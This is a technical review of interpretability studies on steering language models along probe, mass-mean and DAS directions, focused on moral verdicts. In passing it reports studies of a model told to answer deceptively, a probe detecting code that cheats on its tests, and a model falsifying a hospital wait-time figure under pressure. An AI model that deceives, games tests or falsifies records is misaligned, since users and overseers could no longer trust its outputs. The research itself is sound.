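To test capacity, they pushed the activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths. They calculated how far each push moved the output distribution using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The formula's predictions closely tracked the observed changes.

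They then asked how many directions the output is sensitive to. For a given context, the matrix G = JᵀFJ collects the sensitivity in every direction, where F is the matrix that turns small logit changes into probability changes. The capacity of v is √(vᵀGv). If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of G, the effective number of sensitive directions is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If ten directions were equally sensitive and the rest had no effect, this number would be 10. The median was 23.3 in Qwen, 24.8 in Gemma, 30.1 in Mistral and 47.2 in Llama, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. The number was lowest in early layers (8 to 13) and rose to between 37 and 97 in late ones. The sensitive directions also changed with the context.

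With so few of them, most of a randomly chosen direction has little effect on the output. At equal length, probe directions had 37.6% more capacity than random ones. Mass-mean directions had 90.4% more than random ones and 26.4% more than probes. (The figures don't multiply exactly, presumably because of how they were averaged over models and layers.)

An advantage of 26% seems too small to explain the gap in steering. Capacity is proportional to the length of the push, so an experimenter could make up the difference with a push 26% longer. In *AxBench*, the gap remained even when each method used its best strength. Differences in alignment and the damage that longer pushes do to the text probably both contribute.

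The test of responsiveness measured which tokens gain probability under steering. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the gains went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. This was also true of random directions, so the limit comes from the context and not from the choice of vector. The limit is fairly loose, because 2.5% of Gemma's vocabulary is about 6,400 tokens. After a moral question, these would nearly always include "Yes" and "No", so the model's existing certainty is what limits steering there.

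Alignment varied most. For each context, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that raises a concept's probability most efficiently. For most models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2, and a direction taken from another context had only 10% to 40% of the alignment of the context's own best direction. So a single vector for "malice" can't be ideal in every context. But the contexts in these experiments were arbitrary positions in ordinary text. Ratings of motive all come at the same point in very similar prompts, so the best direction may vary much less there.

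Where the push is applied also matters. In one example, the prompt explains that box A is blue and box B is green, then asks for the colour of box A. A mass-mean direction for "green" had an alignment of 0.14 at the last token and 0.88 at the word "green" seven positions earlier. The last token had greater capacity, but pushing at the earlier word had 3.2 times the effect on the answer.

In a larger experiment on 16,000 passages of web text, Shafran and Geva pushed along the mass-mean directions and compared cases where a factor was in its top quarter with cases where it was in its bottom quarter. When only capacity was low, the effect was 84% smaller than when all three factors were high. Low responsiveness alone reduced it by 95%, and low alignment made the push suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The formula multiplies the three factors, so it predicts a weaker effect when one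 of them shrinks. The result is still informative because the formula describes very small changes and could have failed for real interventions like these.

The formula also helped choose where to steer while the model was generating text. At each step, the experimenters steered only the quarter of positions with the largest predicted effect. This beat steering a random quarter in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, with scores 44% higher on average.

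### Probes confined to sensitive directions

If a probe puts weight on directions that later layers ignore, removing those directions should improve steering. Shafran and Geva averaged G over the training texts for a concept and kept the 128 most sensitive of more than 3,500 directions. They trained a logistic-regression probe as before but, after every training step, projected its weights back into the subspace spanned by those 128 directions. They call the result a *causal probe*.

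To test how the methods compared, the models continued 16 neutral openings with each vector added at every step. A language model graded each continuation on how clearly it expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and the score combined the two grades.

| Model | Median gain in steering score over an ordinary probe |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

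Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Most of the gain came from expressing the concept more clearly, and fluency improved only slightly. So an ordinary probe can rely on many directions that help with classification but barely help with steering, and it loses little accuracy without them.

The causal probes often did about as well as the mass-mean directions, which need no Jacobian, so their practical advantage for steering alone is modest. They are more interesting as evidence about why probes fail, though this evidence isn't clear-cut. Restricting a probe to 128 directions could improve its alignment along with its capacity, and steering more strongly can't improve alignment.

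Low capacity is also an unlikely explanation for the failure in Gemma 4, where a push of only 0.7 units along the probe direction stopped the model from giving a digit. Poor alignment fits better because the push changed the output, but not towards higher or lower ratings of harm. This explanation is tentative, since nobody has computed the three factors for this case and the sudden breakdown was not a small, linear change.

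Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe vector to an activation a "type mismatch", an objection that resembles the distinction between filters and patterns. To steer with a probe, they instead look for the change to the activation that brings the probe's score to a chosen value and alters the model's output distribution as little as possible. For small changes, this is proportional to M⁻¹w, where w is the probe's weight vector and M measures how sensitive the output is to each direction.

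Park and colleagues apply the method to the final representation, from which the model directly computes its token probabilities. In one example, they steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs towards their third-person forms. Adding the probe vector gave probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while their method shifted probability from "maintain" to "maintains". *FishBack* (2026) extends the approach to earlier layers by using the Jacobian to carry both the probe and the measure of sensitivity back to the layer being steered.

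Causal probes favour directions to which the output is sensitive, while M⁻¹ favours directions to which it isn't. The methods seem to conflict, but they start from different probes. A probe on the final representation reads something that directly affects the next token, so the remaining task is to avoid side effects. A probe trained at an earlier layer may read something that doesn't affect the output, and the change that raises its score with the least effect on the output could then have no effect at all.

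### A perfect detector that encourages fabrication

The mass-mean direction can have the wrong alignment too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2-2B, a small model that often invents answers to questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. They computed the mass-mean direction from 50 questions about invented things and 50 about real ones. It separated the two kinds perfectly (AUC 1.000). When they steered with it, the model refused less often and fabricated more.

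For comparison, Galeone and colleagues built a refusal direction from the model's output matrix, which has one row per token. A token's logit is the product of its row with the final activation (after a rescaling step), so adding the row to the activation directly makes that token more likely. They averaged the rows of words that open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for words that open an ordinary answer, such as "Yes" and "The". They built a second direction the same way, from cautious openings like "Unfortunately" and confident ones like "Paris".

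Both detectors were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.06 for the mass-mean direction and 0.12 for the detector built from words. They were also nearly perpendicular to each other, with a cosine of 0.11, although both separated invented from real things almost perfectly. Two unrelated directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Part of the 0.12 may come from the word lists, since "I" is on the favoured side of both the word-built detector and the refusal direction, and "The" is on the other side of both.

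Galeone and colleagues suggest that copying dominates the model's output. They read layer 25 through the output matrix and found that the model was about to repeat a fragment of the name, "Nor", with a probability of roughly 99%. Removing the component along the detection direction left this prediction essentially unchanged. Copying can explain why the detection signal has little influence, but not why a push along it should *increase* fabrication. In Shafran and Geva's terms, this reversal looks like negative alignment. If the effect is roughly linear, subtracting the vector should produce more refusals, which would make the direction usable.

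Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detector and a refusal direction does not predict whether steering will work. Their contrasting case was the model's habit of enclosing JSON, a data format, in code-block marks. A direction built from the output matrix removed the marks in every test and also detected them almost perfectly. But a mass-mean direction computed from answers with and without the marks was nearly perpendicular to it. The cosine was therefore close to chance both for a behaviour that was easy to steer and for one that wasn't.

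Results from other models support the same point. In four of them, the cosine between the word-based detector and the refusal direction was between 0.12 and 0.20. It was highest in Llama-3.2-1B, which refused every question about invented things without steering. In Gemma, instruction tuning changed the cosine by at most 0.0003.

Galeone and colleagues instead suggest a functional test of whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The format direction did, but the refusal direction detected invented things with an AUC of only about 0.7. Results from two behaviours don't establish a rule.

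They also rotated the word-based detector 15° towards the refusal direction. On harder questions about invented places and events, steering with the rotated vector raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obvious inventions and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones. It caused one false refusal in 55 questions about real things. They didn't test the unrotated detector on these questions. On an easier set of 20, the unrotated detector reached 85% and the rotated vector 90%, a difference of one answer, so most of the improvement may not come from the rotation.

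### Reading a concept through the output matrix

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, is more optimistic about predicting steering success from the output matrix. Billa uses the logit lens, which applies the matrix directly to an intermediate layer's activations, skipping the later layers. A concept's *linear accessibility* at that layer is the share of prompts for which the correct answer is then the most likely token.

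The main test used 24 concepts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as Europe or Asia. Billa computed the mass-mean vector between prompts with one answer and prompts with the other, added it, and measured how much the target word's probability rose. In five models, concepts with higher accessibility also steered better. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree completely, was between 0.86 and 0.91.

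Probe accuracy was a poor guide to where steering works by comparison. On five broader kinds of task in Gemma-2-2B, a logistic-regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering with mass-mean vectors had no effect at early layers. For sequences such as days and months, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability of the target word by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy can therefore make even a mass-mean direction appear ineffective.

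Billa's explanation is that the output matrix acts on the sum of the activation and the push, so a push works if the matrix maps it to the target word. One exception, "even or odd", supports this. It had moderate accessibility but barely steered, and when Billa passed its steering vector through the output matrix, about 13,000 other tokens ranked above "odd". Billa attributes another failure, "he or she", to a target word that was already likely, which would be a case of low responsiveness. But the paper gives two very different figures for that concept's steering effect, 0.012 and 0.151, and the larger one would make it a success.

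Concepts with near-zero accessibility and near-zero effects also inflate the correlation in the smaller models. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed at 0.84 or more in the three Qwen and Llama models.

The findings of Billa and of Galeone and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The angle that failed as a predictor compares two vectors and doesn't depend on what the model is about to output, while Billa's measure, linear accessibility, starts from the model's activations. In Gemma 2-2B these activations produced "Nor" rather than any word for fictional, so Billa's measure would probably have predicted that the mass-mean direction fails there, though it wouldn't have predicted that the direction makes things worse. Billa's evidence is broader, with 24 concepts in five models compared with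 one main behaviour in Galeone and colleagues, but it covers only concepts whose answer is a single word.

This method is poorly suited to moral concepts. Billa tested no moral concepts. The closest, "dangerous or safe", had an accessibility of zero in Gemma-2-2B and didn't steer, and "positive or negative" steered only slightly. For the factual concepts, accessibility was zero in the first 70% to 80% of layers. Yet the framing direction moved Qwen's moral answers at layers 6 to 15 of 28, before that point. The later layers must have converted this change into something that affects the answer. Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian includes this conversion.

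Another predictor of steering, the squared distance between the class means divided by the total variance within the two classes, doesn't use the model's output. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the mass-mean direction steered, over six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Unlike probe accuracy, the ratio is almost unaffected by coordinates with little variance. In the earlier example with two coordinates, it is 2.0 with or without the low-variance coordinate that made the probe so accurate. The result is only a correlation, and the paper didn't test probe directions.

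Another problem with prediction through the output matrix is that, for moral verdicts, it would favour vectors that steer the answer over vectors that steer the concept. If an act is malicious, the right answer to "Did he mean harm?" is "Yes", and the right answer to "Did he mean well?" is "No". A vector that the output matrix maps to "Yes" has high linear accessibility, but it pushes both answers towards "Yes". A vector for malice should push them in opposite directions, which it can do only if later layers combine it with the question. Testing each vector on both questions would distinguish the two kinds.

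## Which methods find a direction the model uses?

Logistic regression and the difference in means use activations and labels but not the model's answers, so either can produce a direction that has little to do with how the model reaches those answers. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) instead trains a direction so that changing the activation along it changes the model's answer in a predicted way. A compromise is to fit many ordinary probes with different penalties and keep the one that steers best.

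### Training a direction on interventions

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS, which needs pairs of inputs, a base and a source, that differ in the variable of interest. In Tom's event, the base could be the version where he worries about the dog, and the source the version where he wants to get the tenant into trouble. DAS then searches for a single direction as follows.

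1. Start with a random direction v of length 1.
2. Run the model on both texts and store the activations h_base and h_source from the same layer and position.
3. Give the base activation the source's coordinate along v, and leave everything perpendicular to v unchanged: h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v
4. Let the remaining layers continue from h′, and compare the answer with the one that should follow if only the variable had changed. In this case, the rating of Tom's wish to harm should match the rating for the source text.
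5. Adjust v by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, and repeat with many other pairs. The model's own weights stay fixed.

If a variable needs several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps several of the rotated coordinates at once. The usual measure of success is interchange accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network of two neurons that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20° and answers "true" if the two activations add up to more than 1.8. Inputs of (0, 1) produce activations of (−0.34, 0.94), and inputs of (1, 1) produce (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the first input's value in the (0, 1) case with its value from the (1, 1) case should change the answer to "true". Swapping the first neuron's activation gives (0.60, 0.94),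 which adds up to only 1.54. No single neuron represents the first input, but the direction (0.94, 0.34) does. The coordinate along that direction is 0 for inputs (0, 1) and 1 for inputs (1, 1), and swapping it gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88 and changes the answer to "true".

The same paper gives a reason for caution about high interchange accuracy. In one experiment, DAS found a subspace of the language model BERT that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", with 100% interchange accuracy. But a second search split the subspace almost perfectly into two parts, each representing the identity of one word, so BERT had stored the two words there, not the relation between them. A direction for malice could likewise combine representations of simpler things, such as the particular words of the motive sentence.

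DAS can also raise interchange accuracy in a network with random weights that performs its task no better than chance. It did so when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because there was more accidental structure to exploit, but not when the network was small. Language models have thousands of dimensions per layer, so a DAS direction needs testing on pairs that weren't used to train it.

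A failed search is also hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tried to swap the digit carried from one column to the next when a model adds two numbers. It used Boundless DAS, a DAS variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that learns the size of the subspace as well as its orientation. On new problems, the swap produced the predicted sum only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. The models might not represent the carry in this form, or the search might have missed it.

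Still, DAS is the strongest method when the correct answer after each swap is known. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that DAS consistently located causal variables best. This is unsurprising, because DAS was the only method in the comparison that learned its features from these correct answers.

### What a penalty does to a probe's weights

Emneby and colleagues asked whether a probe fitted only to labels would end up near the DAS direction. Their probes predict a continuous quantity, such as a year, by least squares. Ridge regression adds an L2 penalty of strength λ, and they also asked how closeness to the DAS direction depends on λ.

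The theory uses principal components, perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently of one another in the sense that their coordinates are uncorrelated. In these coordinates, the fit splits into a separate problem for each component. If zⱼ is the component's value for text j and fⱼ is the target, both with their averages subtracted, the weight w minimises

Σ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

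Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the component and the target, and n is the number of texts.

As with two classes, chance alone gives an unrelated component some covariance with the target, typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Without a penalty, the component's weight is therefore about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With a penalty, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, so the weight approaches zero as σ does.

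The table applies the formula to three invented components, with n = 8,000 and λ = 10,000, as in the Llama experiment below, and a target with a standard deviation of 1.

| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Weight without penalty | Weight with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, unrelated to the target | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.12 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate, correlation of 0.3 with the target | 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
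| Very loud, unrelated to the target | 160 | 1.8 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Without a penalty, the quiet component gets over seven times the weight of the only informative component. The penalty reduces the quiet component's weight to almost zero and barely changes the informative component's weight.

The formula also suggests why too large a penalty could hurt. When λ/n is much larger than every variance, all components have nearly the same divisor, so the weights become proportional to the covariances. The loud component then gets three times the weight of the informative one by chance. (Its standard deviation of 160 is about that of the most variable component in Llama.) With two classes, such weights point along the mass-mean direction. A mass-mean direction computed from few texts can therefore have the same weakness, though matched pairs reduce this weakness.

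### A toy transformer and Llama's birth years

Emneby and colleagues tested the theory on two models. The first was a four-layer transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained to predict the output of a simple random process. The process moves between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. One can calculate the exact probability of each hidden state from the symbols so far. These three probabilities, called the belief, determine the best possible prediction of the next symbol. The experimenters therefore knew both the belief the probe should read and the correct output for any belief.

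They fitted probes for the belief to every sequence of up to eight symbols. They steered by making the smallest change to the activation that would move the probe's reading to a chosen belief. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the model's prediction after steering and the correct prediction for that belief.

The second model was Llama-2-7B, and the quantity was a person's year of birth. The prompts had the form "[name] was born in 19", so the next digit gives the decade. For 8,000 people, the experimenters took the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. They then swapped the coordinate along the probe direction between two people, as in step 3 of DAS. If the base person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s, the swap should move the model's expected decade from 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the average squared difference,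 in decades, between the model's expected decade and the source person's real one.

They fitted ridge probes with about a dozen values of λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss.

| Model | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Unpenalised probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge probe, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
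| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both models, the unpenalised probe predicted best and steered worst. Its loss on Llama was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe roughly halved that loss, and DAS did only slightly better.

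DAS trains on the intervention loss, so its loss was bound to be low. The ridge probe's closeness to DAS is more informative, because each candidate probe learned only from labels, and the intervention results were used only to choose among about a dozen candidates. Yet one candidate was within 26.3° of the DAS direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. As λ increased, the probe turned steadily from the unpenalised direction towards DAS, then away again once the penalty became too strong.

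In Llama, the ridge probe largely ignored the most variable component, whose variance was about 6,700 times the variance along the probe direction.

The DAS direction steered Llama best, but it is a poor detector of birth years. The experimenters had rescaled the years to a variance of 1, so a probe loss of 0.689 means that a linear reading along this direction explains only about 31% of the variation. Control was also incomplete, with the typical error (the square root of the loss) falling from 3.7 decades to about 2.5. Some of the remaining error may not come from the direction, because the target was the source person's real decade and Llama may give the wrong decade for some people even without intervention.

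### Why held-out accuracy missed the failure

When Emneby and colleagues set aside a fifth of the Llama data, the unpenalised probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the texts used to fit it to 0.38 on the held-out texts. The ridge probe's loss barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have shown that the unpenalised probe overfitted in Llama.

A held-out test would have missed the problem in the toy transformer. The unpenalised probe had a held-out loss of 0.0004, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe, yet it had practically no effect on the output. A held-out test penalises only relationships that fail to recur in new data, and the faint relationship between the quiet components and the belief did recur. That relationship can't have been sampling noise in the main experiment, which used every possible sequence. Emneby and colleagues do not establish its origin.

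As in the earlier two-coordinate example, a push along the probe direction goes mostly into the components with the largest weights, even if they hardly vary. In the toy transformer, one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ had 91.5% of the probe's squared weight, so most of any push went into a component with almost no effect on the output.

Components that have no effect individually might still have one together. To test this, the experimenters reran DAS on only the components with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe. It found no effective direction using the top 7 components in the toy transformer, which had over 99.9% of the squared weight, or the top 100 in Llama, which had only 34.8%. The check is therefore less complete in Llama.

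These results make it plausible that Gemma's harm probe has a penalty problem, but they don't prove it. The theory covers least-squares probes for continuous quantities, whereas the moral probes use logistic regression, and Llama-2-7B is the only full-sized language model in the paper. Neither experiment involved a moral variable. The experimenters also chose λ and measured the intervention loss on the same data. This probably improved the ridge probe's result very little, because there were only a dozen candidate values of λ, but DAS adjusted thousands of parameters, so some of its small lead may come from reusing the data.

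### Choosing the penalty by accuracy

Most researchers who tune a penalty choose the one that gives the highest accuracy on held-out texts. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *RAPTOR* for logistic probes on six models and six datasets, including film reviews, hate speech and sarcasm. They standardised the activations, fitted probes with different penalties, kept the most accurate probe and converted it back to the activations' original units. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 86.6%, about three points higher than with a fixed penalty and four higher than with the mass-mean direction.

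Tuning also made the directions more stable. When Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a fifth of the texts and refitted the directions, the tuned ones had a typical cosine of 0.90 with one another, compared with 0.81 for the fixed penalty. The mass-mean directions were even more stable.

The paper's reported steering success rate of 100% measures the probe's own score. The experimenters pushed each activation along the probe direction until the probe gave the concept a probability of at least 0.9999, or at most 0.0001 when steering away from it. The score rises in proportion to the push, so a large enough push always succeeds, whatever the model then writes. In a separate test of the model's text, a language model judged continuations of neutral film prompts. Continuations steered with the tuned probe expressed the target sentiment more strongly than those steered with a rival method that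 averages many probe directions. The test did not include a mass-mean direction for comparison.

Accuracy can also be nearly useless for choosing between penalties, because probes that classify almost equally well can rely on very different features. Tiwari and colleagues fitted four logistic probes for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one with no penalty and three with penalties of increasing strength. All four were between 98% and 100% accurate on the training texts. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the 30 features with the largest weights in each probe. The unpenalised probe shared about 23 of its 30 features with the probe under the weakest penalty, about 18 with the next, and only 4 with the probe under the strongest.

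### Taking a truth probe apart

Because of this instability, Tiwari and colleagues used a different truth probe in their main experiment, one with no penalty to choose. It comes from a regression that also accounts for whether a statement contains a negation, and it separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. They told Gemma to answer deceptively, showed it factual statements and recorded whether it answered True or False.

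The sparse autoencoder rebuilt each activation from 16,384 features, each with a fixed direction dᵢ and an activity fᵢ that depends on the text. The experimenters ranked the features by how well dᵢ aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how much a small change in fᵢ affected the difference between the True and False logits. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features, which is more than the 2.4 expected by chance but only 11% of each list.

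They then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ for each one, and counted how often the answer flipped. The last column shows the relative change in the probe's reading.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Change in probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entire probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| Features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
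| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Gemma still answered True or False every time. Removing the most aligned features changed the probe's reading over three times as much as removing the features from both rankings, but flipped only half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped. Choosing features by high sensitivity alone worked no better, because removing a feature that is hardly active makes no difference, even if the output would respond strongly to it.

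The gap was smaller in a stricter test, where the experimenters ranked features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the features from both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, while removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%.

It is less clear that the effective features represent truth. In one run with 800 statements, removing the features from both rankings changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 the other way. Gemma had answered True 710 times, so 12% of its True answers and 4% of its False ones flipped. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Features that only favour the word "True" could produce much the same pattern.

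The method also depends on how well the autoencoder captures the probe's signal. Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a second probe, which detects when Qwen3-8B writes code that cheats on its tests, but the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's signal. Removing features flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones, so Tiwari and colleagues drew no conclusions from this case. Another reason for caution is that, in *MIB*, features from sparse autoencoders generally located causal variables no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activations.

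### The methods compared

| Method | Data needed | What success shows | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | Labelled activations | A linear classifier can recover the concept | Best predictions but no effect on the output, in the toy transformer and Llama |
| Penalised probe, penalty chosen by accuracy | Labelled activations, with some held out | The same, usually with a more stable direction | Accuracy may hardly change while the direction changes completely |
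| Penalised probe, penalty chosen by intervention | Labelled activations, and prompts with a known correct answer after each intervention | A direction learned from labels can also move the answer as predicted | Works only if one of the candidates is good; may favour a direction that moves the answer for another reason |
| Mass-mean | Labelled activations from two classes | The average difference between the classes is enough to move the answer | Includes confounds; made Gemma 2-2B fabricate more when it should have refused |
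| Subspace-constrained probe | Labelled activations, and the output's sensitivity to each direction | The part of the probe that affects the output can steer | Often no better than mass-mean |
| DAS | Pairs of inputs, and the predicted answer after each swap | Swapping the coordinate changes the answer as predicted | Can exploit accidental structure, or find a bundle of simpler variables |
| Feature ablation | A trained sparse autoencoder, and prompts | The model's current answers depend on the removed features | The autoencoder may miss most of what the probe reads |

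The subspace-constrained probes are Shafran and Geva's causal probes, which use only the directions the output is most sensitive to. A further risk of methods that train on interventions is that a swap can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use.

The mass-mean direction takes little compute and has no settings to tune, but DAS is worth the extra work when a researcher can state what the answer should be after each swap.

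Researchers have tried only some of these methods on moral judgments. Wu and Shi steered with a logistic probe and with mass-mean directions, and Eugenie Shi steered with logistic probes. Both studies fixed the penalty in advance. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* steered with mass-mean vectors and with sums of autoencoder features, and reports that both methods shifted moral answers predictably. It picked the features whose directions were closest to the mass-mean vector and ignored how active they were, so taking activity into account might work better. No experiment on moral judgments seems to have used DAS or a causal probe, or chosen a penalty by its effect on the verdict.

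### A penalty sweep for moral verdicts

The Gemma experiment could supply most of the materials for such a test. Wu and Shi ran their model on a single consumer graphics card, so computing power is not a major obstacle. Researchers could split the 70 events into, say, 40 for fitting the probes, 15 for choosing the penalty and 15 for the final test. All methods should use the same contrast, for example harm texts against texts about concern for others.

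The sweep would fit logistic probes over a wide range of penalties, once on standardised activations and once on raw ones, because the penalty acts very differently on the two. The comparison should include the mass-mean direction, which probes on raw activations approach as the penalty grows. The experimenter would convert every probe to raw units and record its held-out AUC and its angle to the mass-mean direction.

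The experimenter would then test each direction with the same intervention. For each event, the experimenter runs Gemma on the kind and harmful versions and replaces the kind version's coordinate along the direction with the harmful version's. Gemma then rates whether Tom wanted to harm the tenant and, separately, whether it was wrong of him to report the dog. The target for each rating is Gemma's own rating of the harmful version. This avoids a weakness of the birth-year experiment, where a wrong answer by the model counted against the direction. The score for a penalty is the average squared distance from these targets, and the penalty with the lowest score on the 15 selection events is used in the test.

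Swapping the whole activation at the same position would show how much of the difference passes through that position. Even a full swap may not reproduce the whole change in the verdict, because later layers can also get information about the motive sentence directly from earlier tokens.

To rule out a direction that only makes Gemma give higher numbers, the experimenter can also ask whether it was *acceptable* to report the dog. That rating should fall. Gemma's answers about facts that are the same in both versions, such as whether the lease forbids dogs, should not change. Wu and Shi treated a setting as degraded if more than a fifth of its ratings failed their check on digit probability, and the same rule would work here. Pushes of the same length in random directions would provide a baseline.

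If a stronger penalty on standardised activations made the harm probe steer, the failure at C = 0.5 would be due to a poorly chosen penalty. If only the probes on raw activations worked, the standardisation would be the likelier cause. The birth-year results suggest that an intermediate penalty might steer better than the mass-mean direction, because it suppresses low-variance components without letting the highest-variance ones dominate. If no penalty did as well as mass-mean, there would be little reason to steer with a moral probe.

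## Can a model hold moral information that its verdict ignores?

Steering along a probe direction can fail to change a model's verdict for two reasons. Under the wrong-vector explanation, the verdict depends on the concept, but the probe's weights don't point along the direction in which the model stores it. Under the unused-variable explanation, the concept can be decoded but the verdict doesn't depend on it, so even a vector that captured the concept perfectly would fail. Both explanations predict that steering with the probe fails, so telling them apart takes other experiments.

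| Experiment | If the probe found the wrong vector | If the verdict ignores the variable |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the mass-mean direction | The verdict moves towards that of the other class | The verdict stays the same |
| Patching in the whole activation from a matched text | The verdict moves towards that of the other text | The two verdicts don't differ, so there is nothing to transfer |
| Erasing the mass-mean direction | The verdicts on the two classes move closer together | The verdicts stay the same |

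Patching doesn't use a direction, so a badly chosen one can't spoil the result. But it transfers every difference between the two texts, including unintended ones. Erasure tests whether the model normally relies on a direction, which steering can't show. A null result from erasure is weaker evidence, since later layers may recover the concept from other tokens.

The wrong-vector explanation fits Gemma 4 12B's harm ratings better, because the mass-mean direction changed the ratings and the internal readings of harm largely agreed with them.

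Whether a model uses a variable also depends on the task. Tom's motive for reporting the dog matters to whether he acted badly, but not to whether the lease forbids dogs. A model can even use moral information in its verdict and ignore it when it acts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found this with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct in *Principled Under Pressure*. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office, and the average emergency wait was 38 minutes. Entering a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. The model chose the honest figure when asked what Dana should do, but when the prompt put it in Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

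The model took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the paper's checks, more often than in versions without the pressure. But the model reasoned before it judged, while it had to choose its action by replying with a single letter. It went against its judgment less often when it first reasoned about the stakes.

### Sympathetic and condemning versions of one event

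*Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) argues that a model can ignore moral information at one stage of training and use it at a later one. It compares the pretrained version of Gemma-3-4B, which has only learned to predict text, with the instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to answer users.

The dataset contains 100 events, half from *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*, each written in three versions of 400 to 900 characters. In one event, the servant Hodor holds a door shut against the dead so that others can escape. The sympathetic version praises his loyalty, the condemning version focuses on the family that used him and left him there, and the abstract version describes the event without names. The verdict was the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" at the last token, so a higher value means a stronger lean toward calling the actions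 justified.

| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy, sympathetic or condemning | 0.92 (layer 25) | 0.97 (layer 14) |
| Mean verdict on sympathetic minus condemning version | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% confidence interval of that shift | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Events with a positive shift | 51% | 83% |
| Cosine of framing and judgment directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

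The probes were logistic regressions on standardised activations, tested on events that were excluded from their training data in every version. They were at least 85% accurate at every layer of both models. Yet the pretrained model's verdict hardly differed between versions of an event. In the other model, the mean shift was 12.18 logits, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by nearly 200,000. The median shift was 6.83, so a minority of events with very large shifts pulled up the mean.

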